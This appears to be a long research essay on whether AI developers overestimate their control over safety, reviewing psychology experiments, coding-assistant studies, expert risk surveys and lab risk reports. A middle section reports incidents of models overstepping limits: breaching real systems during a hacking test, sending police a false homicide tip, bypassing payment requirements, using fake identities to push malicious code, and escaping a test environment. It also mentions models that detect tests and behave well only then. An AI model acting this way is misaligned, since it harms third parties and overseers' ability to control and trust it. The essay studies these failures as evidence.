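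Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain patterns regular enough to learn, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because similar weather systems recur and forecasters learn by the next day whether it rained.

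Traders get feedback just as fast, but it is very ambiguous. If a trader calls the direction of prices correctly 52% of the time, it would take roughly 4,900 independent trades to have an 80% chance of telling that trader from one who is guessing. In the meantime, either trader could have a good year and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Driving gives immediate feedback on some skills and little on others. A driver who brakes too late or takes a bend badly feels it at once, but one who fails to notice a child about to step into the road will usually pass by without ever knowing. In a study by Horswill, Waylen and Tofield (2004) that Doğan describes, drivers rated themselves better than others at both handling a car and spotting hazards, but they inflated their ratings more for spotting hazards, the skill that predicted their accidents. Poor feedback would explain this difference well, though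 the researchers did not test whether it was the cause. Accidents are rare and easy to blame on somebody else. Preston and Harris (1965) reported that drivers tended to think themselves better than average even after a crash that put them in hospital.

Feedback in AI safety work is similarly mixed. Tests of a filter against known attacks give an engineer quick, clear feedback, so she ought to judge those attacks well. She gets much worse feedback on whether the filter will stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. By the time someone discovers that a new attack gets past the filter, the lab may have replaced both the filter and the model, and the patterns she learned on one model may not apply to the next.

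Developers get hardly any feedback on their estimates of the most serious risks. If a lab estimates that each of its models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the true chance is 3%, there is still about a one-in-five chance that 100 releases will produce no more than one disaster, which would fit the lab's estimate. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance each day to an event with a true chance of 30% would be found out within a few weeks.

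Weather forecasters also have an easier question to answer, because they can't affect the rain. They estimate how likely it is, then see whether it falls. A lab has to judge both how likely harm is and how much its own safeguards reduce it. Forecasters' success is therefore good evidence that experts can learn to state accurate probabilities, but little evidence that they can learn to judge their own influence.

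## Surveys, forecasts and experiments with people who build or use AI

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly tests AI developers for the illusion of control by comparing their estimates of their own influence with the true amount.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), researchers tested language models for the illusion of control. They told a model that an organisation had hired it to supervise a business activity that normally succeeds half the time. They added one of Langer's cues, such as competition or deep involvement, and counted any estimated chance of success above 50% as an illusion of control. This scoring would be unfair to a human developer, because a good supervisor may well raise the success rate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is more relevant to people's judgments. It argues that AI tools can lead people to overestimate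 their control over events, but it reports no experiment.

The closest test involved members of the public. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 Americans to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then predict how strongly it would show various traits. The participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than it was by the researchers' measure.

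The study measures how well people foresee the effect of their own instructions, so it bears on control. But the researchers measured that effect from the model's internal activity as it read the instructions, not from the conversations. In their own checks, this measure tracked sycophancy only moderately well and truthfulness poorly. They also warn that converting coarse ratings to a finer scale may have made the predictions look too extreme. That alone could make someone who rightly expected an empathetic chatbot seem to expect too much empathy. The study also can't show that writing the instructions caused the error, because no one predicted the behaviour of a chatbot that used someone else's instructions.

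### What programmers believed about their tools

The best-known experiment on how people misjudge AI tools comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. At the end of the study, the programmers estimated how much AI had helped.

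| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards, they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but they had actually needed about 119.

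The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI, so they were not bad at estimating time in general. They went wrong in judging the difference AI made, which is the kind of judgment people make in a contingency task. They could also choose not to use the AI tools, and Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers overused the tools because they overrated them.

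The programmers worked both with and without AI, unlike the people who gave Batatrim to nearly every patient. Each completed about seven tasks without AI and eight or nine with it, and reported their own working times. They still misjudged the difference, perhaps because tasks vary so much in length that nobody could notice a 19% difference across so few. A safety team that sometimes switches a safeguard off may therefore learn little unless someone also pools the results and calculates the safeguard's effect.

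The trial is weak evidence for an illusion of control, because the outside experts, who had not used the tools on these tasks and had no work of their own at stake, were even less accurate than the programmers. The comparison is imperfect because the programmers also knew more about their projects, but a widely shared belief that AI saves time explains the pattern better than the programmers' involvement does.

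The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 programmers. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 39%. A reanalysis, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), used a method designed for small samples and got an interval from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. Neither interval comes near a 20% saving, so the programmers were wrong about how much AI had helped even if it did not slow them down.

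The tools have since improved. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%), and 4% less among 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). The true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and others would not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It regards the results as very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown.

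The belief that AI saves programmers a fifth of their time was wrong in early 2025. By the end of that year it may have been about right for the returning programmers, even if their judgment had not improved. Programmers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the later data, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial speedup, compared with 6% overall.

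People make similar mistakes outside programming. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a 20-question test on which people using ChatGPT thought they had got about 17 right but actually got about 13. They still scored about three points higher than an earlier group without AI. The experiment measured how much people overestimated their performance, not their control.

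### Confidence in code written with an assistant

Judgments about security are closer to those that matter in a lab than judgments about speed are, because code can work and still let an attacker in. In the classic experiment, which is now dated, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 could not.

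On a task to add a record to a database, about 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code that an attacker could hijack by typing database commands into a form, compared with one of the 14 people without it. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did, although their answers were often less secure. Among people with the assistant, those who had written insecure code trusted it more than those who had written secure code did.

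In a later test, the assistant made less difference to confidence. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, paid 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot ran GPT-4o, now an old model. On the harder task, 91% of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without. But no solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

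After each task, the developers rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases, eight without Copilot and three with it. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these ratings, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

So the professionals were overconfident with or without the assistant. This was more likely due to ignorance than to an illusion of control. On the easier task, for example, no developer added a check that the program was connecting to the right server, and anyone who didn't know about that check couldn't have noticed it was missing.

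The developers also had more control than they used. Only two deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all knew that the researchers would assess security. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened the saved conversations and added one request for Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated security protocol, but left several flaws in the harder task.

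### Writing prompts and adjusting a system

If involvement inflates confidence, people should trust an AI system's output more after working on the prompt. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people accepted the assistant's answer 43% of the time after prompts of more than 500 characters, compared with 16% after prompts of fewer than 50. But a long prompt also gives the assistant more information, so the extra trust may be justified. People who changed the assistant's settings or reworded their requests tended to write more secure code. One setting controlled how much the assistant's answers varied. On an encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave insecure solutions, compared with 70% of those who didn't.

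Prompting gives people real influence over the results they get from AI. According to MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models*, when people switched to a better model, half of their improvement came from the model and half from changes in how they wrote their prompts. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that people who stop after one prompt miss more of ChatGPT's usefulness than they realise. This is the opposite of an illusion of control, since they could have had more influence by continuing.

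*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) set minimum prompt lengths for people using AI to write stories, in order to separate the effect of effort from the habits of people who write more. People who had to write longer prompts felt more strongly that the story was theirs, though the effect levelled off at higher minimums. They had good reason to feel this way, because their stories also resembled their prompts more closely. The experiments did not measure whether people trusted the stories, which is different from feeling that the stories were their own.

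*Reactive Writers* (2026) provides better evidence of a mistaken sense of control. Participants wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a question. They felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, yet the suggestions influenced which ideas they wrote about. One participant said the assistant had partly convinced them that the disadvantages were greater, and they had begun to think less about the advantages. The study did not compare a numerical rating of control with a known amount of control, so it doesn't show how large the error was. Participants were also judging control over their own writing, whereas developers must judge control over what a model does.

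People who customise a chatbot companion also report feeling more in control of it. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) speculates that this may inflate their trust, but the study did not examine how the chatbots behaved.

The strongest experiments on adjusting a system predate today's chatbots. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had 288 people predict how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or not use them at all. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20.

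People were considerably more willing to use the model if they could change its predictions. In a second study, the size of the permitted changes made little difference. In a third, people who could make changes were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was superior. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found the same main effect, with 74% of people choosing the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51% when they could not. Explaining how the model worked had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

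These experiments measured reliance and confidence, but participants did not rate how much influence their changes had. The people who preferred to roll their own dice but wouldn't pay to do so showed that wanting some control need not involve a false belief. Still, if people rely on a model about as much when allowed a small change as when allowed a large one, their reliance does not reflect their real influence. An engineer might likewise come to accept an automated monitor because they can slightly adjust its threshold, even if the adjustment hardly affects what the monitor catches.

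In the original studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people predicted better when they could adjust the model, because many would otherwise have rejected it and relied on their own worse predictions. If the model had been worse than its users, the same freedom could have made their predictions worse. A lab that lets its staff adjust a safeguard should therefore expect them to use it more, but their greater use isn't evidence that the safeguard works.

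### Errors about capability and errors about safety

Safety judgments also depend on what the next model will be able to do, which most people have recently underestimated. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders expected it to be slightly too fast. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

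Forecasts about the same 18 months are not independent. If AI progresses faster than expected, nearly everyone will be wrong in the same direction on nearly every question, so a long list of misses may amount to one large surprise. Showing that people habitually underestimate AI would require several such periods, including some in which progress was slower than expected.

Underestimating what AI can do does not automatically make someone overconfident about safety. For a harm that requires some dangerous ability, the risk from a model is roughly

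risk = P(model has the ability) × P(safeguards fail, if it has).

Suppose a lab's staff think there is a 5% chance that their next model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack, and a 20% chance that their safeguards would fail to stop it. They put the risk at 1%. If the model in fact has a 50% chance of having this ability, the risk is 10%, ten times their estimate, even though the staff were right about their safeguards and had no illusion of control.

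The mistake has this effect because the staff are relying partly on the model being too weak to do harm. If they had assumed from the start that it would have the ability, they would have put the risk at 20%, and a poor forecast of its abilities would not have made them overconfident. Underestimating a model can also make the second probability too low. A team that has tested its safeguards only on weaker models may not expect the next one to detect when it is being tested and behave well only then.

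If a lab plans to use AI to find flaws in its safeguards, underestimating AI can also make it too pessimistic about safety, and overestimating AI can make it overconfident. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their tools at a time when most forecasters were underestimating how fast benchmark scores would rise. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns how much a current tool helps with familiar work and the second concerns how much better future models will be. But since people misjudge AI capability in both directions, we can't infer a bias about safety from a single bias about capability.

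Predicting how a system will behave is different from predicting what it can do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid people to predict the choices AI would make on behalf of a human user in problems about money, risk and dealing with others. Participants overestimated how closely the AI's choices would match human ones. This mistake about alignment could make an AI system seem safer than it is. The participants did not help build the AI, so an illusion of control can't explain their mistake.

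### High estimates of risk

Surveys of experts seem to contradict the claim that people in AI are overconfident about safety. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued as they were. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%.

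A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, so these numbers don't estimate the chance of human extinction. Averages can also hide wide disagreement. If 80% of the experts had said 10% and the rest 67.5%, the average would still have been 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The panel may have been more worried than the field as a whole, since people willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk have probably thought about it more than most.

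The survey also asked what would happen if organisations and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks. With those steps, the experts put only five of the 24 above 10%. The difference between the two scenarios is their estimate of how much the steps would help. An illusion of control would make that estimate too high, and even experts who are very worried about AI could have one. Nobody can yet check whether the estimate is too high, because the survey asked about events up to 2030.

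People inside the labs are worried too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of about 3% for this century.

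This is good evidence that working at a lab doesn't make everyone complacent about AI, but much weaker evidence about how people judge their own systems. According to the same newsletter, Hubinger considered current models low-risk. That is consistent with a high estimate of the risk from the field as a whole, since the models of the next decade may be far more dangerous than today's. But only the estimate for current systems is evidence of whether people trust their own safeguards too much. Signing a letter is even weaker evidence, because an employee might want the whole industry to slow down while believing that her own company is the careful one.

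Comparing insiders with outsiders is difficult because neither group is a random sample. The most worried employees are the most likely to sign a letter about risk, and those who find the risk intolerable may already have left. People may also join a lab because they believe they can make it safer. Suppose that working on a lab's safety team reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. People considering a job there guess at this effect, and their guesses are spread evenly from an increase of one point to a reduction of three, so they are right on average. If only those who expect a reduction of more than one point take the job, the new staff will expect an average reduction of two points, twice the true figure. A survey would then find that the lab's staff overrate their influence, even though the job has not biased anybody.

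A more useful survey would ask staff at two labs to rate the risk from their own latest model and from the other lab's. Both groups should see the same test results and descriptions of safeguards for both models, because otherwise people might reasonably trust the safeguards they know more about. If each group rated its own model as safer, at least one group would be wrong, but this would not show whether the cause was an illusion of control or loyalty to an employer. To separate the two, the survey would also have to compare the ratings of each safeguard's builders with those of equally informed colleagues.

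## Labs' safety judgments compared with later findings

Surveys show how worried AI developers are, but not whether they are right. Checking that requires comparing a lab's dated judgment with later evidence. A handful of such cases now exist, mostly from Anthropic, which publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

### How much AI was speeding up research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it when its models improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. A lab moving that fast has less time to understand each model before it builds the next.

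Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it had not reached the threshold. The company wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It was also less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing researchers. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by that date. They also thought the public report understated the acceleration, because figures in a private version implied a factor of 1.97. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for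 its stock market listing that it had met the threshold.

The August judgment may have been right, even though the November decision looks like a correction. Anthropic based its November decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

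| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| Private version, as METR calculated | 1.97 times |
| METR, November, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The estimates cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable. METR's own figures, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Such data are too imprecise to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03.

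The understatement seems to have been more in what Anthropic published than in what its staff believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Whoever wrote it was not overconfident on this point, but people who read only the public version had less reason to doubt the conclusion.

Outsiders had been further off than Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and cites Greenblatt's expectation as another example. In June, METR (2026) had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on 38 hard software tasks and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Because these people had not built the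 models, their errors suggest that the cause was missing information rather than involvement in development, as with the economists who forecast how much AI would help programmers.

The staff were also judging AI's influence on research rather than their own. Researchers who underrate AI's share of the progress may be overrating their own, which would be a kind of illusion of control. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is too uncertain to test this.

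In October, Anthropic warned investors in the filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it revised the filing to add that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. A threshold can restrain a lab only if the lab notices before crossing it. To the extent that Anthropic had counted on noticing in time, it had overestimated its control. But Anthropic explained that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, which would have delayed any lab, even one with a modest view of its control.

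### Conclusions that held up

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) accepted Anthropic's judgment that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. However, the evaluators worked largely from material Anthropic gave them, so they could have shared its mistakes, like the observers in the yoked experiments.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May because of later evidence, including its own tests, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

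Miscounting a survey answer is an ordinary error that doesn't need a psychological explanation. If we scored labs only by whether their conclusions proved true, we would count the February conclusion as a success and miss the weak reasoning behind it.

### Safeguards that were not working as staff assumed

The August report also disclosed a clearer mistake, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though the rating was still no higher than "low".

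For those eleven months, anyone who relied on the classifier for full protection was overestimating it. This fits the broad definition of an illusion of control, but the cause could simply be a failure to check. An outsider who had read the same description of the safeguard would have made the same mistake.

The gap also let the company check whether signs of misuse were more common while part of the protection was missing, a comparison that safety teams can rarely make.

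Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of several models in what it believed was a simulation with no internet connection. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the environment online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the incidents Anthropic eventually found involved four models, all in tests built by the same partner.

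Anthropic's staff seem to have relied too much on an arrangement with someone else, so misplaced trust and missing information explain this case better than an illusion of control does.

In a reassessment that September, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody was telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The actions it described included exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms on websites and getting around requirements to pay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). During an internal statistics project, one model took vote-count data that was available only for a fee, although nobody had asked it to.

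Anthropic described these incidents as much less severe than the earlier ones, with "minimal real-world impact". The September judgment may therefore still be right about serious attacks, but it would be wrong as a prediction that the models would respect limits in everyday work.

The false police tip is the best documented of these cases. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July, the model found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip claiming it might have information.

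The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

Of all these cases, this one most resembles misjudged control. Staff wrote instructions, apparently expected them to keep the model from doing harm, and were wrong. They may also have expected monitoring to catch whatever the instructions missed. But there appears to be no record of how likely they thought a harmful action was, so we don't know whether they were overconfident. People who have no illusions about their influence also commonly leave something out when they write a list of prohibitions.

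Other organisations have had similar surprises. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute neither built nor sells the model, so pride in the product and profit don't explain why it failed to anticipate this. An OpenAI agent also escaped a security test and breached systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times.

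MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its Grok chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Musk later said he had tried and failed to fix Grok's behaviour by changing its instructions, and complained that the problem lay deeper in the model. If staff expected the original instruction to make Grok blunter but no less accurate, they overestimated how precisely they could steer it, though we would need their prediction from before the change to be sure. Musk's complaint at least suggests that he noticed the limits of his influence after trying to fix the model.

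### Precautions taken before a danger was established

Labs have also acted on unconfirmed dangers. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter measures against theft of the model and against its use to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company called the measures precautionary and provisional because it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. Similarly, Anthropic did not wait for current models to show the doubling before deciding in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold.

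These cases suggest that labs don't always assume the best, but they don't show that labs are too cautious, even if the dangers turn out not to have existed. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if a model has a dangerous ability. If there is a 5% chance that it does, the safeguard would prevent $2.5 million in losses on average, so the lab should adopt it even though it will prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

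A precaution can also reflect confidence in one's own control, and a lab that is right to add protection can still be wrong about whether it is complete. Anthropic was cautious about what Opus 4 could do, but it released the model, relying on its safeguards to make the release acceptable. The classifier gap concerned the same general area of risk.

### What Waymo can measure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has far better evidence of its system's safety. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

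Suppose human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles, or 270 over the same distance. An 82% reduction would leave about 49. Chance could easily move that number by about 15 in either direction, which would still put the true reduction between roughly 76% and 87%. Even if the company's engineers have illusions about their work, a crash count over that many miles would let them correct those illusions.

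Labs have released too few AI models to show from experience alone that catastrophe is very unlikely. To be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per release, a lab would need about 3,000 releases without one, all carrying similar risk. Labs release a few models a year, and each model differs from the last. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that repeated satisfactory use can raise people's reliance on an AI system faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures may be "too infrequent to restore calibration". Their paper offers a framework and no new measurements, but the calculation above supports their point about infrequent failures.

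Waymo has less evidence from its mileage about how its cars behave in unusual situations, so its overall crash rate can be excellent and still reveal little about such situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company said no collisions or injuries resulted.

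### Incentives and other explanations

Labs have strong reasons to want their systems to be safe enough to sell. Anthropic proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as saying that the company's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

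Competition has also affected labs' safety rules. Anthropic's old policy, which Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development if it lacked the safeguards that a model's abilities required. Anthropic abandoned this commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would not make the world safer while others carried on. People can reach that conclusion with an accurate view of their own influence, since it rests on the belief that one company's influence is limited.

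Some incentives work against reassurance. A company selling shares can be sued for hiding a risk, which may be why Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had missed past accelerations. Faster research may also attract investors but bring stricter safety obligations. Evaluators have incentives too. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

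Comparing staff's private beliefs with their public statements helps to distinguish an illusion of control from an incentive to protect the company. Staff who have the illusion should be too confident in private as well, while staff who are protecting the company should be more worried in private than in public. The two versions of the August report fit the second pattern better, although Anthropic may have had legitimate reasons for the omissions. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

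A reasonable judgment can look bad after the models change. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once the data included recent internal models. This does not necessarily mean that someone who made the lower estimate misread the evidence available at the time.

Deadlines are a plausible cause of these mistakes, but none of these accounts links a particular mistake to a launch date. Evaluators, like labs, have to judge models on less evidence than they would like. For example, METR used a minimal set of tasks in its June test of Mythos 5 to get a quick answer.

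Misjudged control could explain the false police tip, the Grok instructions and perhaps the classifier gap. We do not know how confident the people responsible were beforehand in any of these three cases, or whether equally informed colleagues were less confident. Missing information better explains the dispute over acceleration and the test environment that was online by mistake.

### Why these cases give no error rate

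A failure becomes public only if somebody detects it and then decides to disclose it. Suppose two labs each make 1,000 safety judgments.

| | Careful, open lab | Careless, secretive lab |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments | 50 | 200 |
| Detected | 40 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| Published | 36 (90% of those detected) | 12 (20% of those detected) |

A careful lab could make a quarter as many mistakes as a careless one and still publish three times as many, so the number of cases from Anthropic may reflect its openness more than how often it makes mistakes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing several errors in August that it had no obligation to disclose. Even so, the public sees only what Anthropic allows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part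 of the report, states that Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Critics select cases as well. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, compiled its list to show that developers have little control over their models. It had no reason to include cases where a model did what its developers intended.

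We also don't know how many judgments labs make. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of what models did, but a single false belief about a network connection could affect one transcript or thousands. Dividing the known incidents by the number of transcripts would give a rate of incidents per transcript, which doesn't measure how often staff were wrong.

Excessive caution is even harder to find in the public record, because withholding a model that would have been safe produces no incident to report. If a lab releases a dangerous model, someone may eventually discover the harm. Published cases would therefore make labs look overconfident even if they were overcautious just as often.

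## Experiments on reducing the illusion and overconfidence

Without an error rate, a lab can't know how much correction its staff's judgments need, if any, but it can still ask which methods have made other people's judgments more accurate. The best-tested come from the experiments in which people give imaginary patients a useless drug. Researchers in this field often call the mistaken belief that the drug works a causal illusion. They treat the illusion of control as the case in which the supposed cause is one's own action.

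### Withholding the action

According to Matute and colleagues, people recognized that an action was useless when experimenters asked them to find out how much control they had and advised them to act on about half of the trials, so that they also saw what happened when they did nothing. People who were trying to get the good outcome acted more often and thought they had more control.

Acting half the time reduces the number of coincidences between the action and the good outcome, and it also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a doctor sees 40 patients, and 75% recover with or without the drug. The typical chance error in her estimate of Δp is

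√[0.75 × 0.25 × (1/treated + 1/untreated)].

If she treats 20 patients, the error is about 14 percentage points. If she treats 36, it is about 23.

A doctor who treats only 4 patients has just as poor a comparison as one who treats 36, but she sees very few coincidences and will probably give the drug a low rating. She will be right by luck if the drug is useless, but may well miss an effect if it works. So people who act less and then claim less control have not necessarily become better judges.

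The advice doesn't always make much difference, either. In Blanco and colleagues' second experiment with flashes on a screen, people told to press the space bar on half of the trials did so 48% of the time, and people encouraged to press often did so 65% of the time. Their average ratings of control were 26 and 31 out of 100, a gap that chance could easily produce. Within both groups, people who pressed more often rated their control higher, but, as with Batatrim, they may have pressed more because they already believed they had control.

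### Costly actions and rival explanations

*The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) reports that side effects make people use a useless drug less and believe in it less. Seventy-four psychology students each saw 50 patients, 35 of whom would recover with or without the drug. Some students knew that the drug gave every patient a severe and permanent rash. The share of patients they treated was about 34 percentage points lower than among the other students, and they rated the drug's effectiveness about 22 points lower out of 100. After the researchers allowed for how often each student used the drug, the side effects made no reliable difference to the ratings.

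This experiment didn't include a drug that worked, so we can't tell whether the cost made students more accurate or just less impressed by any drug they seldom used.

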